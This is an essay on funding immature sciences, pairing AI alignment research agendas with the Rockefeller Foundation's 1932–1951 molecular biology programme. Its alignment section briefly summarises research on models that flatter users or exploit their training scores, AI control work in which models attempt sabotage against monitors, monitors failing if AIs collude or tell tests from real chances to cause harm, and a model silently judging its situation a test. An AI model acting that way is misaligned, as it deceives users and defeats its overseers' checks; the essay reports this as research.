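# Lessons for AI alignment funding from philanthropy's bets on immature sciences

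## What makes a science immature, and what a funder must decide

An immature science is a field whose researchers do not yet agree on which problems matter, which methods to use or what would count as an answer. Private donors have funded many such fields. The Rockefeller Foundation backed molecular biology from 1932, before the field had that name. The philanthropist Katharine McCormick paid for much of the research behind the contraceptive pill. Since about 2015, a small number of donors have supported research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. A funder of an established field can ask the field's leading researchers to rank proposals and then fund the top ones. Donors to an immature field have no such ranking to rely on, and may not learn for many years whether they chose well.

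### Science before its first paradigm

The usual account of how a science matures comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that a mature science rests on a paradigm, which is a concrete achievement, such as Newton's optics, that a whole community accepts as the model for further work. Researchers who accept it also accept a view of which facts matter, which instruments to trust and what a good solution looks like. Kuhn called the period before a science has a paradigm "pre-paradigm"; alignment researchers usually say "pre-paradigmatic".

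Optics before Newton was in that state. One school thought light was particles leaving bodies, another a change in the medium between body and eye, and a third an interaction between the medium and something the eye gave off. Each school concentrated on the phenomena it explained best, and made ad hoc additions to explain the rest or left them for later. Writers had no common beliefs they could take for granted, so each rebuilt the subject from its foundations and argued with the other schools as much as he studied light. Kuhn insists that these men were scientists and that Newton drew on what they found, but he still calls the sum of their work "something less than science".

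Electricity in the early eighteenth century is the better documented case. One group of experimenters thought attraction was fundamental and explained repulsion away as a mechanical rebound. Another thought the two were equally basic. Neither group could explain much about conduction. A third group pictured electricity as a fluid running through conductors, which explained conduction but did not explain attraction and repulsion well. Although their theory had obvious gaps, members of this third group had the idea of bottling the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than anything else to win acceptance for his theory, although the theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. After that, the electricians stopped arguing about fundamentals and took up narrower and harder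 problems.

Peer review, in which specialists judge a colleague's proposal or paper, depends on a shared standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, an accepted model solution supplies the standard for judging an answer, and also suggests new puzzles and ways to attack them. Without one, reviewers judge by the standards of their own schools. Suppose a panel from the attraction school had met in 1740 to consider a proposal for storing electric fluid in a jar. Its members could have rejected it on the correct grounds that the fluid theory failed to explain most known effects of attraction. A mixed panel that averages its scores has a different problem, because it favours work that no school objects to over work that one school thinks vital.

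That argument follows from Kuhn's picture and does not measure how real panels behave. It also does not show that a donor judges better alone. A donor who replaces the panel with a programme officer, the foundation employee who finds, judges and recommends grants, may have picked a school of thought without noticing.

Kuhn himself called his division between the two periods "much too schematic", since each early school had something much like a paradigm of its own. He also acknowledged that his evidence came from the physical sciences, and he set apart fields such as medicine and technology, which exist to meet an outside need. Alignment belongs at least partly with these fields, because its researchers want safe machines as well as explanations. They can therefore agree on the goal while disagreeing badly about how to reach it. Maturity is thus a matter of degree, and a donor does better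 to ask which parts of a field have a shared test of progress than whether the whole field has a paradigm.

### Alignment and its rival agendas

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure. They choose the data and the measure, but they do not directly choose what the system ends up pursuing, and a model can learn to flatter its users or exploit the scoring. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, invited applications in *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), which described the central fear as systems that "might pursue goals that no one gave them" and harm people in the process. The fear grows as systems become more capable, because most current methods rely on people or weaker models being able to catch a system's mistakes.

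Open Philanthropy listed 21 research areas in response. They belong to several agendas, which are lines of research that each have their own view of the problem and of what would solve it. Four of these agendas show how much the views differ.

The agenda closest to ordinary engineering treats misalignment as a set of faults in current models that researchers can find by testing and remove by training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes much of its team's work this way in *Alignment*. The team develops methods and data for training, then tests whether the model stays honest and harmless in varied circumstances. A single experiment can take less than a day, and a fix can go into the next model.

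Interpretability researchers see a different obstacle, which is that nobody can read what a network is computing. The ambitious version of their agenda aims to break a network into components that people can understand. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a survey of the field, estimates that 100 to 200 people work on this full time. Nobody can say how long the ambitious version would take. A modest version looks for particular warning signs inside a model and can produce useful results much sooner.

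AI control researchers assume that a model may already be misaligned and study whether its overseers could still prevent harm. They design ways to monitor and restrict the model, then have a model attempt sabotage to test whether the safeguards hold. The lag between a grant and usable results is fairly short, but the results may not stay useful for long. Open Philanthropy expects that some of these safeguards could fail once AI systems can collude without detection or can reliably tell a test from a real opportunity to cause harm.

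Theorists want principles for predicting how a system will behave in untested situations. Open Philanthropy compares this to nuclear power plants and orbital rockets, which people trust because of validated theories. Such research may also be the slowest to produce results. Open Philanthropy warns in the same document that early, fundamental work in any field often takes "many years or even decades" to yield usable techniques.

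A researcher working on one agenda can think another nearly worthless. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, granted that the theorist Paul Christiano was the most respected alignment researcher in most circles, but dismissed his programme at the time as "galaxy-brained math proofs", arguing that progress in deep learning had come from experiment and rough intuition. That may be right, but an electrical researcher of the attraction school would have judged the fluid theory in the same way, by the kind of success his own school had achieved.

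### How immature alignment is in late 2026

Much of the recent evidence for immaturity comes from inside the leading laboratories. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly": efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from its long-term aim of fully understanding models to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team, also among the best equipped in the field, had announced a similar change about a year earlier, which *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which experiments give feedback. These changes do not prove that the older aim was mistaken.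 Lindsey's reasons include new needs, such as investigating real incidents of misbehaviour and monitoring models that now do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Basic questions are open too. Many interpretability researchers had set aside the single neuron as a unit of analysis and trained separate tools to find better units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons work about as well as the trained methods for steering a model's behaviour, though usually less well than trained classifiers for detecting harmful text. Like the electricians, these researchers disagree about what the elementary phenomena are.

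A result from Google DeepMind is even harder to fit into any agreed theory. Developers often train a model on example answers written by another model, the "teacher", and an obvious way to prevent a bad habit is to delete the examples that display it. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, reported that this often works "surprisingly poorly" and discussed seven hypotheses about the reason. For two of the habits, they found small sets of prompts where using a different teacher's answers removed the habit but dropping the prompts did not. It is not unusual at the edge of any science to have seven possible explanations for one failure, and how researchers choose among them matters more. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, as a shared basis for testing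 the "qualitative arguments that currently dominate the discussion".

The other side has a serious case. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy, that already had public benchmarks. The agents searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and improved it against the benchmarks. The best methods substantially reduced all ten faults, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to longer simulated conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents beat 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This is close to what Kuhn called puzzle-solving, in which researchers work on a familiar kind of problem with an accepted test and a reasonable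 expectation of success.

Parts of interpretability have developed similar habits. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn another's internal state into plain text and a second to rebuild the state from that text, with the accuracy of the rebuilt state serving as the score. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model took its situation to be a test without saying so. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that more capable models have so far also been better aligned on several measures, and that the field needs many rounds of experiment more than one clever idea. It adds that alignment is still improving too slowly for the rising stakes.

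The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults because benchmarks existed for them, and they contrast these faults with problems that are hard to supervise, such as finding out what a model knows but does not report. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), which announced the same experiment, says that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging" even though common failures are measurable. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic writing as evhub (2025), called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* but said he remained very worried about future ones. So researchers can accept every benchmark result and still disagree about how much of the problem is left. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses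 that the work is 10% to 20% done, but researchers have no agreed unit for checking such a figure.

Alignment also has a specialised journal now, Alignment Journal, which pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with each paper. This doesn't show that the field is mature. Kuhn associated new journals with a field's first paradigm, but only for the period before having a journal became prestigious in itself. One submission under review surveys more than twenty proposed ways to keep control of a superintelligent system and concentrates on the limits of each. A donor can reasonably rely on ordinary reviewers for work on measurable faults in present models, but alignment remains immature in Kuhn's sense on the question of what would make much more capable systems safe.

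### Five decisions and three grades of success

A donor to such a field must decide whom and which problem to fund, for how long, how much to stake on one line of work, and when to stop.

The choice of people depends on the form of the grant. A project grant pays for a specified piece of research over a fixed period, which assumes that the applicant can say in advance what will be worth doing. Person-based funding avoids that assumption by letting the researcher decide how to use the money, but the donor then needs a way to recognise good researchers in a field with no agreed achievements to judge them by.

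Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its list of research areas was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It also set a high bar for new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, while granting that every approach now under discussion might prove insufficient. The policy is defensible, since weak proposals are presumably common where nobody can test them, but it shows how a funder's expertise steers a field. The call also expected single projects to run from six months to two years, and researchers who must show results in that time have a reason to avoid questions that would take ten years.

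Kuhn's history gives some support to concentration, which means putting most of a budget into one field or agenda. The fluid theorists found the Leyden jar because they committed themselves to a partial and partly wrong idea. Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon's remark that "truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." But a patron in 1735 could not have known which school would produce the jar, and one who funded only the attraction school would have paid for competent work and missed it. Exit, a funder's planned or forced end to its support, is also difficult because any early school can treat its failures as problems for further research. Disappointing results alone therefore seldom show that a donor should leave.

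Whether a bet succeeded depends on which of three claims the donor wants to make. The weakest is that the field grew, with more researchers, papers and centres. Field-building, which means funding fellowships, conferences and training, aims directly at growth, and the results are easy to count. But growth is a poor measure of understanding. The study of electricity matured in the half-century after 1740, though experimenters found few new kinds of electrical phenomena in that time. A stronger claim is that the field produced knowledge that later researchers could build on. The strongest is that the grant had a counterfactual impact, meaning that the work would otherwise have come later or never. At least two investigators independently invented the Leyden jar in the early 1740s. A patron of either could have claimed to have helped produce real knowledge, but without his support someone else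 would still have invented the jar at about the same time.

Alignment donors also face a possible deadline, which affects all five decisions. They want results before transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their timelines, the probabilities they assign to different arrival dates, vary widely. Research that takes ten years to produce results is useless for this purpose if the deadline is five years away. If a donor thinks there is a 30% chance that the deadline is more than ten years away, a ten-year programme has at most a 30% chance of finishing in time, and a lower chance of succeeding, since it may fail for other reasons. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy noted that many AI researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade, but it thought there might still be enough time for fundamental work to matter.

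The experiment by Chen and colleagues suggests that AI itself may shorten the lags, though their evidence covers only faults that a benchmark can measure. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* warns against waiting for that help, because developers will meanwhile use AI where the stakes are higher. Philosophy of science doesn't seem to offer a faster way. *There is no royal road to alignment*, by a philosopher of science who had been asking everyone she met how to speed up research, reports that the best answer she found was also the most trivial, which was to do more empirical work, build more models and test them.

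## The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology, 1932 to 1951

In January 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation chose Warren Weaver, a mathematician with no training in biology, to direct its natural sciences division. For much of the next two decades he funded scientists to apply the instruments and methods of physics and chemistry to living things, work he named "molecular biology" in 1938. Admirers treat the programme as the model of a bet on a young science. In May 2026 FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research, called Weaver "the greatest scientific grant funder of all-time". It credited him with molecular biology, the Green Revolution in farming and early recognition of computing's promise (the Foundation helped pay for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on artificial intelligence). In *The Management of Science*, a 1976 study of the Foundation's archives, the historian Robert Kohler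 wrote that budget cuts and office politics played a large part in shaping the programme.

### Buildings before research

In the 1920s the Rockefeller boards mostly gave universities money for buildings and endowment. The International Education Board spent $16 million on the natural sciences between 1923 and 1929 and earmarked 1.6% (about $256,000) for research. A sister board put $12.2 million into the natural sciences in the United States, earmarked 1.1% for research, and gave 98% to nine institutions. The officers called this approach "make the peaks higher". They expected strong universities to serve as models and competition to push the others to improve or fail.

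The policy also protected the Foundation. It was very rich and answered to no electorate, and its trustees feared being accused of dictating to science. A gift for a building left the choice of research to the university. Committees of the National Research Council, a scientists' body, handled fellowships, so the Foundation's officers did not have to choose between individuals. Wickliffe Rose, who ran both education boards, and his colleague Abraham Flexner also objected to grants to single investigators, which they thought were little better than charity for academics.

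By the mid-1920s research cost more, alumni gave more to universities, and the Foundation's endowment was fixed, so Kohler argues that it could no longer dominate academic science through capital grants. In 1928 Raymond Fosdick, John D. Rockefeller's chief counsel, merged the boards into one Foundation with five divisions and made university research its main business. Rose and Flexner, who both bitterly opposed the change, retired that year. From 1929 to 1932 the Foundation spent $11.9 million on the natural sciences. It still put 67% of that into capital and gave only $368,000, about 3%, to individuals for their research.

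### A plan that shrank

The division might easily have concentrated on something else. Its director in 1930, Herman Spoehr, was a plant physiologist who wanted to support the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, but he resigned in August 1931. Max Mason, the Foundation's president and a mathematical physicist, then turned to Weaver, his former student and co-author at the University of Wisconsin. According to *Warren Weaver*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences (Rees, 1987), Weaver told the trustees to expect the most striking progress in biology, but said he was the wrong man to direct it.

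Weaver's idea was common. The geneticists around T. H. Morgan already expected the next great advance to be a chemical account of the gene, and chemists had spent the 1920s promoting biology as a field full of opportunities. Kohler finds nothing new in Weaver's conception except his perspective as an outsider. Because Weaver belonged to no biological discipline, he thought about large problems and who might have the tools to work on them, and cared little about which department those people worked in.

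Weaver's first plan, from the autumn of 1932, covered nearly all of natural science, including the physics and chemistry of "vital processes", the earth and atmosphere, genetics, quantitative psychology, the structure of matter and the theory of probability. Mason struck out psychology and all the minor topics in physical science. That left only vital processes (with genetics) and earth science, and the trustees dropped earth science in 1934. The Depression explains much of this narrowing, since the yield on the Foundation's securities had fallen from 6.59% of book value in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933. Kohler thinks the cuts probably helped Weaver by removing distractions. The concentration that admirers now treat as his doctrine was therefore at first partly an economy measure. The division made it a principle in its 1933 programme statement, which put the choice of field before the choice of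 leading people and institutions within it. The statement also set aside a small sum for "unpredictable but unquestionable opportunities". One such opportunity came in 1941, when Weaver arranged the money for Howard Florey's trip to reach American companies that could grow his penicillin mould in quantity.

After the cuts, Weaver's topics overlapped almost everywhere with those of Alan Gregg, the director for medical sciences, whose main interest was psychiatry. In December 1933 the two men presented their work to the trustees as a single programme on "psychobiology", a scientific study of human mind and behaviour built up from the glands, nerves and genes. This protected Weaver politically. Many people blamed physical science for the slump, and there was talk of a moratorium on research, so a division that funded the chemistry of cells needed to show a human purpose. In February 1934 Weaver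 made that case to the trustees with fervour, raising the prospect of cures for glandular disorders, a psychology that anyone could use every day, and a genetics good enough "to breed, in the future, superior men".

Weaver was already moving away from all this by 1935. In 1937 Fosdick, who had succeeded Mason as president, gave hormones, nutrition and sex biology to Gregg, and Weaver pressed for organic and physical chemistry in their place. Kohler thinks the shelter was probably critical to Weaver's later freedom, but it also makes his success harder to judge. The programme largely failed to meet the promises of 1934, since it produced no science of man. Later praise is based on an aim that Weaver explained plainly to the trustees only after the economy had recovered and they had come to trust him.

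### The project grant

Weaver had planned to combine fellowships awarded by expert committees, small grants of $100 to $1,000 for former fellows, and large institutional grants for whole departments. The financial crisis of 1933 and 1934 stopped the institutional grants and the small ones, so he settled on a compromise, the project grant. It averaged about $6,700 a year and usually ran for three years, so a typical project cost about $20,000. The university paid the overheads. Most projects applied a physical technique to a biological problem, and scientists from different departments often worked together on them.

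By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 of them, 31 in the United States and eight in Europe. Sixteen were in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in hormones and nutrition, and six in genetics. At first he relied on the National Research Council's committees for advice. As he learned whose opinions to trust, he and his officers began to look for scientists themselves, and they could often discreetly influence a proposal before it reached the trustees. This affected who received the biochemistry grants. Only a few went to biochemists in the usual academic sense, and none went to the older leaders of American biochemistry. Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work, and a panel of those leaders would presumably have disagreed.

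Weaver's project grants depended less on the applicant's foresight than the term "project grant" suggests, because he often funded the same person for years. The Foundation supported Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to biology, from 1937 until the mid-1940s. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, observes that historians who disagree about much else in the programme seem to agree that it backed particular people more than lines of research.

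One of the early grants went to The Svedberg, a chemist at Uppsala in Sweden, to develop his ultracentrifuge for biochemistry. The machine spins a solution so fast that large molecules sink through the liquid, and a chemist can work out their weight from their speed. The measurement bore on a basic dispute about living matter. Many biologists of the time explained it by the laws of colloids, which describe how particles clump together, and said little about single molecules. If a protein had one definite weight, it was probably a definite molecule, and a chemist could hope to find its structure.

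In 1924 Weaver and Mason had published a paper that, as Rees notes, turned out to contain the basic mathematical theory of this kind of instrument. As the division's director and the Foundation's president, they were therefore unusually well placed to judge Svedberg's proposal, but also more likely than most to be fond of it.

The Foundation later paid for several of the first ultracentrifuges in the United States. Svedberg boldly concluded from his measurements that all proteins consist of standard sub-units. *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) describes how this encouraged others to look for regular repeating patterns in proteins, which later biologists found to be the exception. Around 1960, after Svedberg's theory had been abandoned, the ultracentrifuge was still standard equipment for researchers studying how cells control their genes and enzymes, a problem that nobody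 had clearly formulated when he got his grant.

Another grant, in 1934, went to the chemist Harold Urey and a group of Columbia University biologists and biochemists to study living things with heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Heavy hydrogen behaves almost like the ordinary kind, so a biochemist can label a substance with it, feed the substance to an animal and trace where the atoms go. Rudolf Schoenheimer and Hans Clarke made this kind of tracing one of the programme's clearest successes. A donor can fund a measuring tool like this without knowing which theory it will support.

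### The appraisal of 1934

The trustees approved the joint programme in December 1933 and at the same meeting set up a committee, chaired by Fosdick, to review everything the Foundation did. Income was down, and payments on commitments made in the 1920s were about to peak. Some trustees also doubted that long-term research was what the country needed.

Ernest Hopkins, a trustee and the president of Dartmouth College, was one of them. He wrote to Fosdick in November 1934 that the Foundation had invested too heavily in "remote futures" and had neglected the present so badly that civilisation "may never reach the future". He pointed to juvenile crime, unemployment and bread lines, and suggested spending a large part of the money on a study of crime.

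Hopkins was right that research with a long lag is worth less if society may collapse before anyone can use it. A trustee in 1934 who put the chance of collapse within twenty years at 30% should have valued a twenty-year programme 30% lower. That is a serious discount, but it would rarely make a strong programme worth less than a weak one. To justify moving the money, Hopkins also needed to show that a study of crime would make collapse noticeably less likely, and nothing in the passages that Kohler quotes supports that. Civilisation's survival does not refute Hopkins, because he was talking about odds, and a world war began five years later.

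The scientific advisers disagreed about planning. Simon Flexner, who chaired the group that examined Weaver's division, directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, which gave its department heads complete freedom. He argued that a funded plan would tempt scientists into problems that did not really interest them and deprive other work of support. He also denied that there was a programme at all, since physical and chemical methods were general tools. He found it odd that mathematicians and physicists were steering biology, and suspected that the officers, "captivated by their own notions", had imposed those notions on laboratories. Henry Dakin, who ran a private laboratory in physiological chemistry, wanted less plan and "more scientific opportunism". William Howell, a retired physiologist, also feared interference but accepted long-range goals, provided that a few well-endowed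 institutions pursued them.

Fosdick got little from these reports, and asked David Edsall, the dean of the Harvard Medical School and a trustee, for an informal opinion. Edsall had supported Weaver throughout, but he thought Mason and Weaver were promising too much, and found no dependable evidence that large sums would bring quick results. He expected a "slow, painstaking accumulation of knowledge" that would probably prove profoundly important within a few decades. He was willing to pay for promising schemes, even risky or expensive ones, but advised against a comprehensive plan built on the hope that money alone would produce results.

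Edsall's forecast was the most accurate of the group. James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA in 1953, nineteen years after the forecast, and the first protein structures followed in 1958 and 1959. Olby adds that practical uses still seemed far away in the 1960s, until the discoveries of the 1970s, roughly forty years after the forecast, made it possible to manipulate genes.

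Flexner's doubts also had some merit. In a May 1936 progress report, Weaver admitted that a considerable part of the support had increased the quantity of research in his fields without significantly changing its nature or quality. He defended the program by pointing to a few grantees whose work he thought was changing biology's direction. They included Linus Pauling and William Astbury, who were working out the structures of large biological molecules, and the physicist Niels Bohr's group in Copenhagen, which was using radioactive tracers. But four years into the program, even a well-informed officer could not reliably tell which of his grants would matter. Weaver's list also included Dorothy Wrinch, whose theory of protein structure turned out to be wrong, and the division had funded other work on "mitogenetic radiation", rays that dividing cells supposedly gave off, which other laboratories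 could not confirm.

Fosdick's report criticised the Foundation for following its enthusiasms too far and asked for more attention to practical application. The trustees abolished the discretionary grants that universities had spent as they liked, trimmed fellowships outside the chosen fields, and told the officers to direct small grants towards their special programmes. Each of these changes gave Weaver and the other officers more control, which was the opposite of what Flexner wanted. Kohler considers Fosdick's steady protection crucial, because a board whose instructions changed with the economic news could not have sustained a long-term plan.

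### How young the field was

The name "molecular biology" did not exist until 1938, which fits FreakTakes's summary of Weaver's method as specialising in "an extremely young field". His grants fit it less well. He kept funding for embryology small because he thought chemical and X-ray methods would not be ready for it for some time. He supported nutrition only where it touched the biochemistry of vitamins, because government agencies and drug companies already paid for the rest. Biophysics was the most immature of the candidates, without agreed problems, departments or jobs, and Weaver called it "an orphan subject". Building it up would have required the Foundation to endow chairs, construct laboratories and train recruits, which it was unwilling to do in 1938. In a memorandum to a new foundation, Weaver recommended biophysics to donors with faith and patience.

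Weaver increasingly funded biochemistry, cell physiology and genetics. Kohler describes these as established disciplines with well-defined problems and techniques, a record of success, and undeveloped areas that new instruments could open up. In Kuhn's terms, Weaver was working at the edges of several fairly mature sciences. A grantee with an ultracentrifuge could produce a result that biochemists had to take seriously, even if they disagreed with the grantee about its meaning. This probably made the bet safer than the usual account implies, and it limits what funders of a field with no shared tests can learn from the case.

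The size of the bet is also uncertain. FreakTakes puts the field's share of the division's budget at about 80% for roughly two decades before 1953, but Kohler's figures suggest a smaller share at the start. Thirty-nine grants of average size would have cost about $260,000 a year. Rees puts the division's budget at roughly $2 million a year, though part of that must have gone to commitments left over from the 1920s. Weaver estimated that the experimental biology programme made about $90 million in grants between 1932 and 1959. That averages $3.3 million a year, well above the early budget, so much of the money must have gone out in the later years.

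### Fifteen laureates out of eighteen

The best-known evidence for the programme is a count made by the geneticist George Beadle in the late 1960s. He identified eighteen people who had won Nobel prizes between 1954 and 1965 and had been involved in some aspect of molecular biology. Fifteen of them had received help from the Rockefeller Foundation, on average more than nineteen years before the prize. (FreakTakes repeats the figures but mistakenly refers to eighteen prizes instead of eighteen laureates.) Weaver rightly thought the interval more significant than the total, because a foundation could reach fifteen out of eighteen without any foresight by funding people who were already famous. An average interval of nineteen years puts the typical first grant between 1935 and 1946, when most of these people were still unproved and the programme was fairly cheap.

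Beadle was not a neutral judge, since the division had funded his early work and he was a laureate of those years. Who counts as a molecular biologist is also partly a matter of judgment. If his count missed three laureates whom the Foundation had never helped, the correct share would be 15 out of 21, or 71%, instead of 83%.

A bigger difficulty is that the count gives the share of laureates who had Rockefeller money, whereas a donor deciding whether to copy Weaver needs the share of Rockefeller grantees who did outstanding work. That depends on the number of grantees. Kohler gives 39 projects by the end of 1934, many with several scientists each, and no total for later years. If the whole $90 million had gone out in grants of $20,000, there would have been 4,500 of them. The real number was well below that because some grants to institutions were large, but several hundred recipients seems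 a cautious guess. Fifteen laureates among 500 grantees would be 3%. That might still be an excellent return, but much of the other funded work could have been forgotten.

The count also depends on how much of the field the Foundation covered. Suppose it had funded half of the researchers who had a realistic chance of a prize, and had chosen them at random. It would then have expected nine of the eighteen laureates, and would have got fifteen or more about once in 265 tries. If it had funded 70% of them, it would have got fifteen or more about one time in six. (This treats the laureates as independent of each other. Many shared prizes or laboratories, so a lopsided count could come about by luck more easily than these odds suggest.)

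The share of the field that Rockefeller funded is unknown but was probably high. Rees says that the division's $2 million was a large percentage of all the money available for research in the United States in 1932. CSPO's *Science Spawned by Foundations* ranks the Foundation first among prewar funders of biomedical research. García Deister, drawing on the historian Susan Wright, reports that private foundations like Rockefeller were the main source of money for biological research in the United States and allied countries until 1945. Weaver was also looking for anyone who could bring physical methods to biology. The count of laureates is therefore good evidence that Rockefeller money reached most of the important people early, but weak evidence that the officers could identify future laureates among the applicants.

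Testimony from grantees is more direct evidence of what would have happened without the money. Delbrück wrote to Weaver in 1967 that without the Foundation he "would hardly have been able to make my contributions to biology". Delbrück was writing to his patron out of gratitude, and Rees concedes that such comments are hard to assess. But the claim is specific, and Delbrück's work was influential. He and Salvador Luria built up the Phage Group, which studied how viruses that infect bacteria reproduce, and in which Watson trained.

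### Abir-Am's objection and the replies

Historians have often credited the Foundation with a large part in creating molecular biology. *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* reports the common view that Weaver's division played a vital role in preparing for the field's emergence in the 1930s and 1940s. Lily Kay argues in *The Molecular Vision of Life* that the field did not develop at random.

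Pnina Abir-Am attacked this view in a 1982 article, which García Deister summarises. Abir-Am argued that Weaver's policy was technology transfer. It paid carefully chosen scientists, often good administrators, to apply the techniques of physics to biological problems, and she called the result a colonisation of biology by physics. The Foundation was one of the steadiest sources of money between 1930 and 1960, but she argued that this does not show it did much to create molecular biology as a discipline, which took shape in the 1960s, long after governments had become the main patrons. She accepted that the Foundation had speeded up the turn towards molecules in the life sciences, but judged its contribution to the new discipline to be more apparent than real.

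Four historians replied in the same journal in 1984. John Fuerst argued that physics had given biology tools and had also settled which problems would count as molecular biology. Edward Yoxen doubted that technology transfer had been central. He had argued elsewhere that the Foundation organised its grants around fundamental problems to change what biologists would accept as an explanation. Ditta Bartels asked in her title whether the policy had been a success or a failure, and Robert Olby defended Weaver's support of Astbury and Pauling. Abir-Am answered that Fuerst and Yoxen had mistaken the officers' philosophy for their policy. The officers may have believed that physics would one day explain life, but in her account they ran an investment strategy for moving techniques from one science to another.

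Olby's later history partly supports each side. He rejects the idea that any conquest by the physicists lacked biological thinking, but he also denies that most of the founders were physicists. Of the eleven he lists, only Crick, Delbrück and Maurice Wilkins had trained simply as physicists, while Watson, François Jacob and Jacques Monod had trained in biology and Luria in medicine. He credits the methods of genetics and virology as much as those of physics.

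Olby also distinguishes the molecular biology of the 1930s and 1940s, which Weaver named and which centred on proteins, from the later and better-known science of DNA. In the earlier period, most researchers assumed that genes were made of protein. The decisive contrary result came in 1944, when Oswald Avery and two colleagues showed that DNA could pass an inherited trait from one strain of bacteria to another. They worked at the Rockefeller Institute, which Flexner had run on the opposite principle to Weaver's. As late as 1945, Pauling and Beadle were asking the Foundation for $6 million over fifteen years for a plan centred on protein research. The programme had bet on the wrong molecule, but this did much less harm than one might expect, because X-ray crystallography, tracers and ultracentrifuges also worked on nucleic acids.

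In 2011, García Deister extended Abir-Am's critique with the case of the operon, Jacob and Monod's 1961 explanation of how a bacterium switches a group of genes on and off. The usual histories present the operon as the solution to gene regulation, a fundamental problem of biology, but García Deister argues that nobody had posed the problem in that form beforehand and that it was missing from the great problems in Pauling's 1945 plan. At the Pasteur Institute in Paris, Jacob was studying viruses that lie dormant inside bacteria, while Monod, on another floor, was studying how bacteria start to make an enzyme when they meet a certain sugar. They had a problem of gene regulation to solve only after they realized that their results could be instances of the same phenomenon. She concludes that anyone who rejects the thesis of the Foundation's central role must also stop describing molecular biology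 as a field that set out to solve problems defined in advance.

One case cannot show how a whole field developed, and the Foundation deserves some credit in this one because it supplied apparatus to the Pasteur Institute in the mid-1950s, when Monod became head of a department there. But the case is evidence that funders cannot count on being able to list the right problems at the start.

The dispute is narrower than its tone suggests. Even Abir-Am conceded that the Foundation accelerated biology's turn to molecules, which is a counterfactual impact. The record supports this and a strong claim about the Foundation's effect on a few people and instruments. Nobody has shown how many years sooner the turn came because of the money, or that it would never have come without it. Geneticists and chemists were already moving toward molecules in 1930.

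### The move to agriculture

A 2013 Rockefeller Archive Center history dates the end of the programme to 1951. By then, progress in molecular biology had begun to attract government and industry, which could fund it on a far larger scale. Weaver drew up the exit plan himself. The case for leaving was that another Rockefeller dollar would add little to a field that richer funders wanted to support. This reasoning did not require the field to have reached any scientific milestone, and the structure of DNA was not discovered until 1953.

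Some of the funding continued after 1951. The Pasteur Institute got its apparatus after that year, and Weaver's own total of $90 million runs to his retirement in 1959. The Foundation's way of working also outlasted the programme. According to Physics Today's *A postwar guide to winning a science grant*, the private foundations gave later funders an influential template for deciding on grants. One large difference, Kohler points out, is that the government agencies were much bigger and relied on peer review, so their directors had less personal discretion than Weaver.

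Weaver wanted the Foundation to turn to agriculture, where biological research could help fight hunger. It had run a crop programme in Mexico since 1943, and its agricultural work in the 1950s and 1960s helped start the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through poorer countries. The Archive Center attributes the move partly to what molecular biology could offer plant breeders. But breeders produced the new varieties by conventional crossing, so the Green Revolution counts as a second bet by the same officer and does little to show that the first one succeeded. When the Foundation returned to rice research in 1984, nobody had yet made a DNA map of the plant. Scientists it funded completed one by 1988 and carried out the first experimental genetic transformation of rice by 1990, more than fifty years after Weaver's first grants.

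## The Macy conferences and the Dartmouth workshop

Weaver's grants mostly paid for experiments. Paying researchers from different disciplines to meet can cost far less, and two American foundations tried this with the study of minds and machines. Between 1946 and 1953 the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, a medical charity, held ten conferences on what became known as cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1956 the Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on "artificial intelligence", a term the organisers had introduced in their application. Cybernetics influenced many fields but never became an established discipline in American universities. Artificial intelligence did, although the Dartmouth workshop was by most accounts a disappointment.

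### Ten conferences on feedback

Cybernetics began with feedback, in which a system measures the effect of its action and uses the result to correct the next one, as a thermostat does. In 1942 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth told a small meeting that feedback could explain purposeful behaviour in animals and machines. Two of his listeners, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the anthropologist Gregory Bateson, later pressed Frank Fremont-Smith of the Macy Foundation for a series of conferences.

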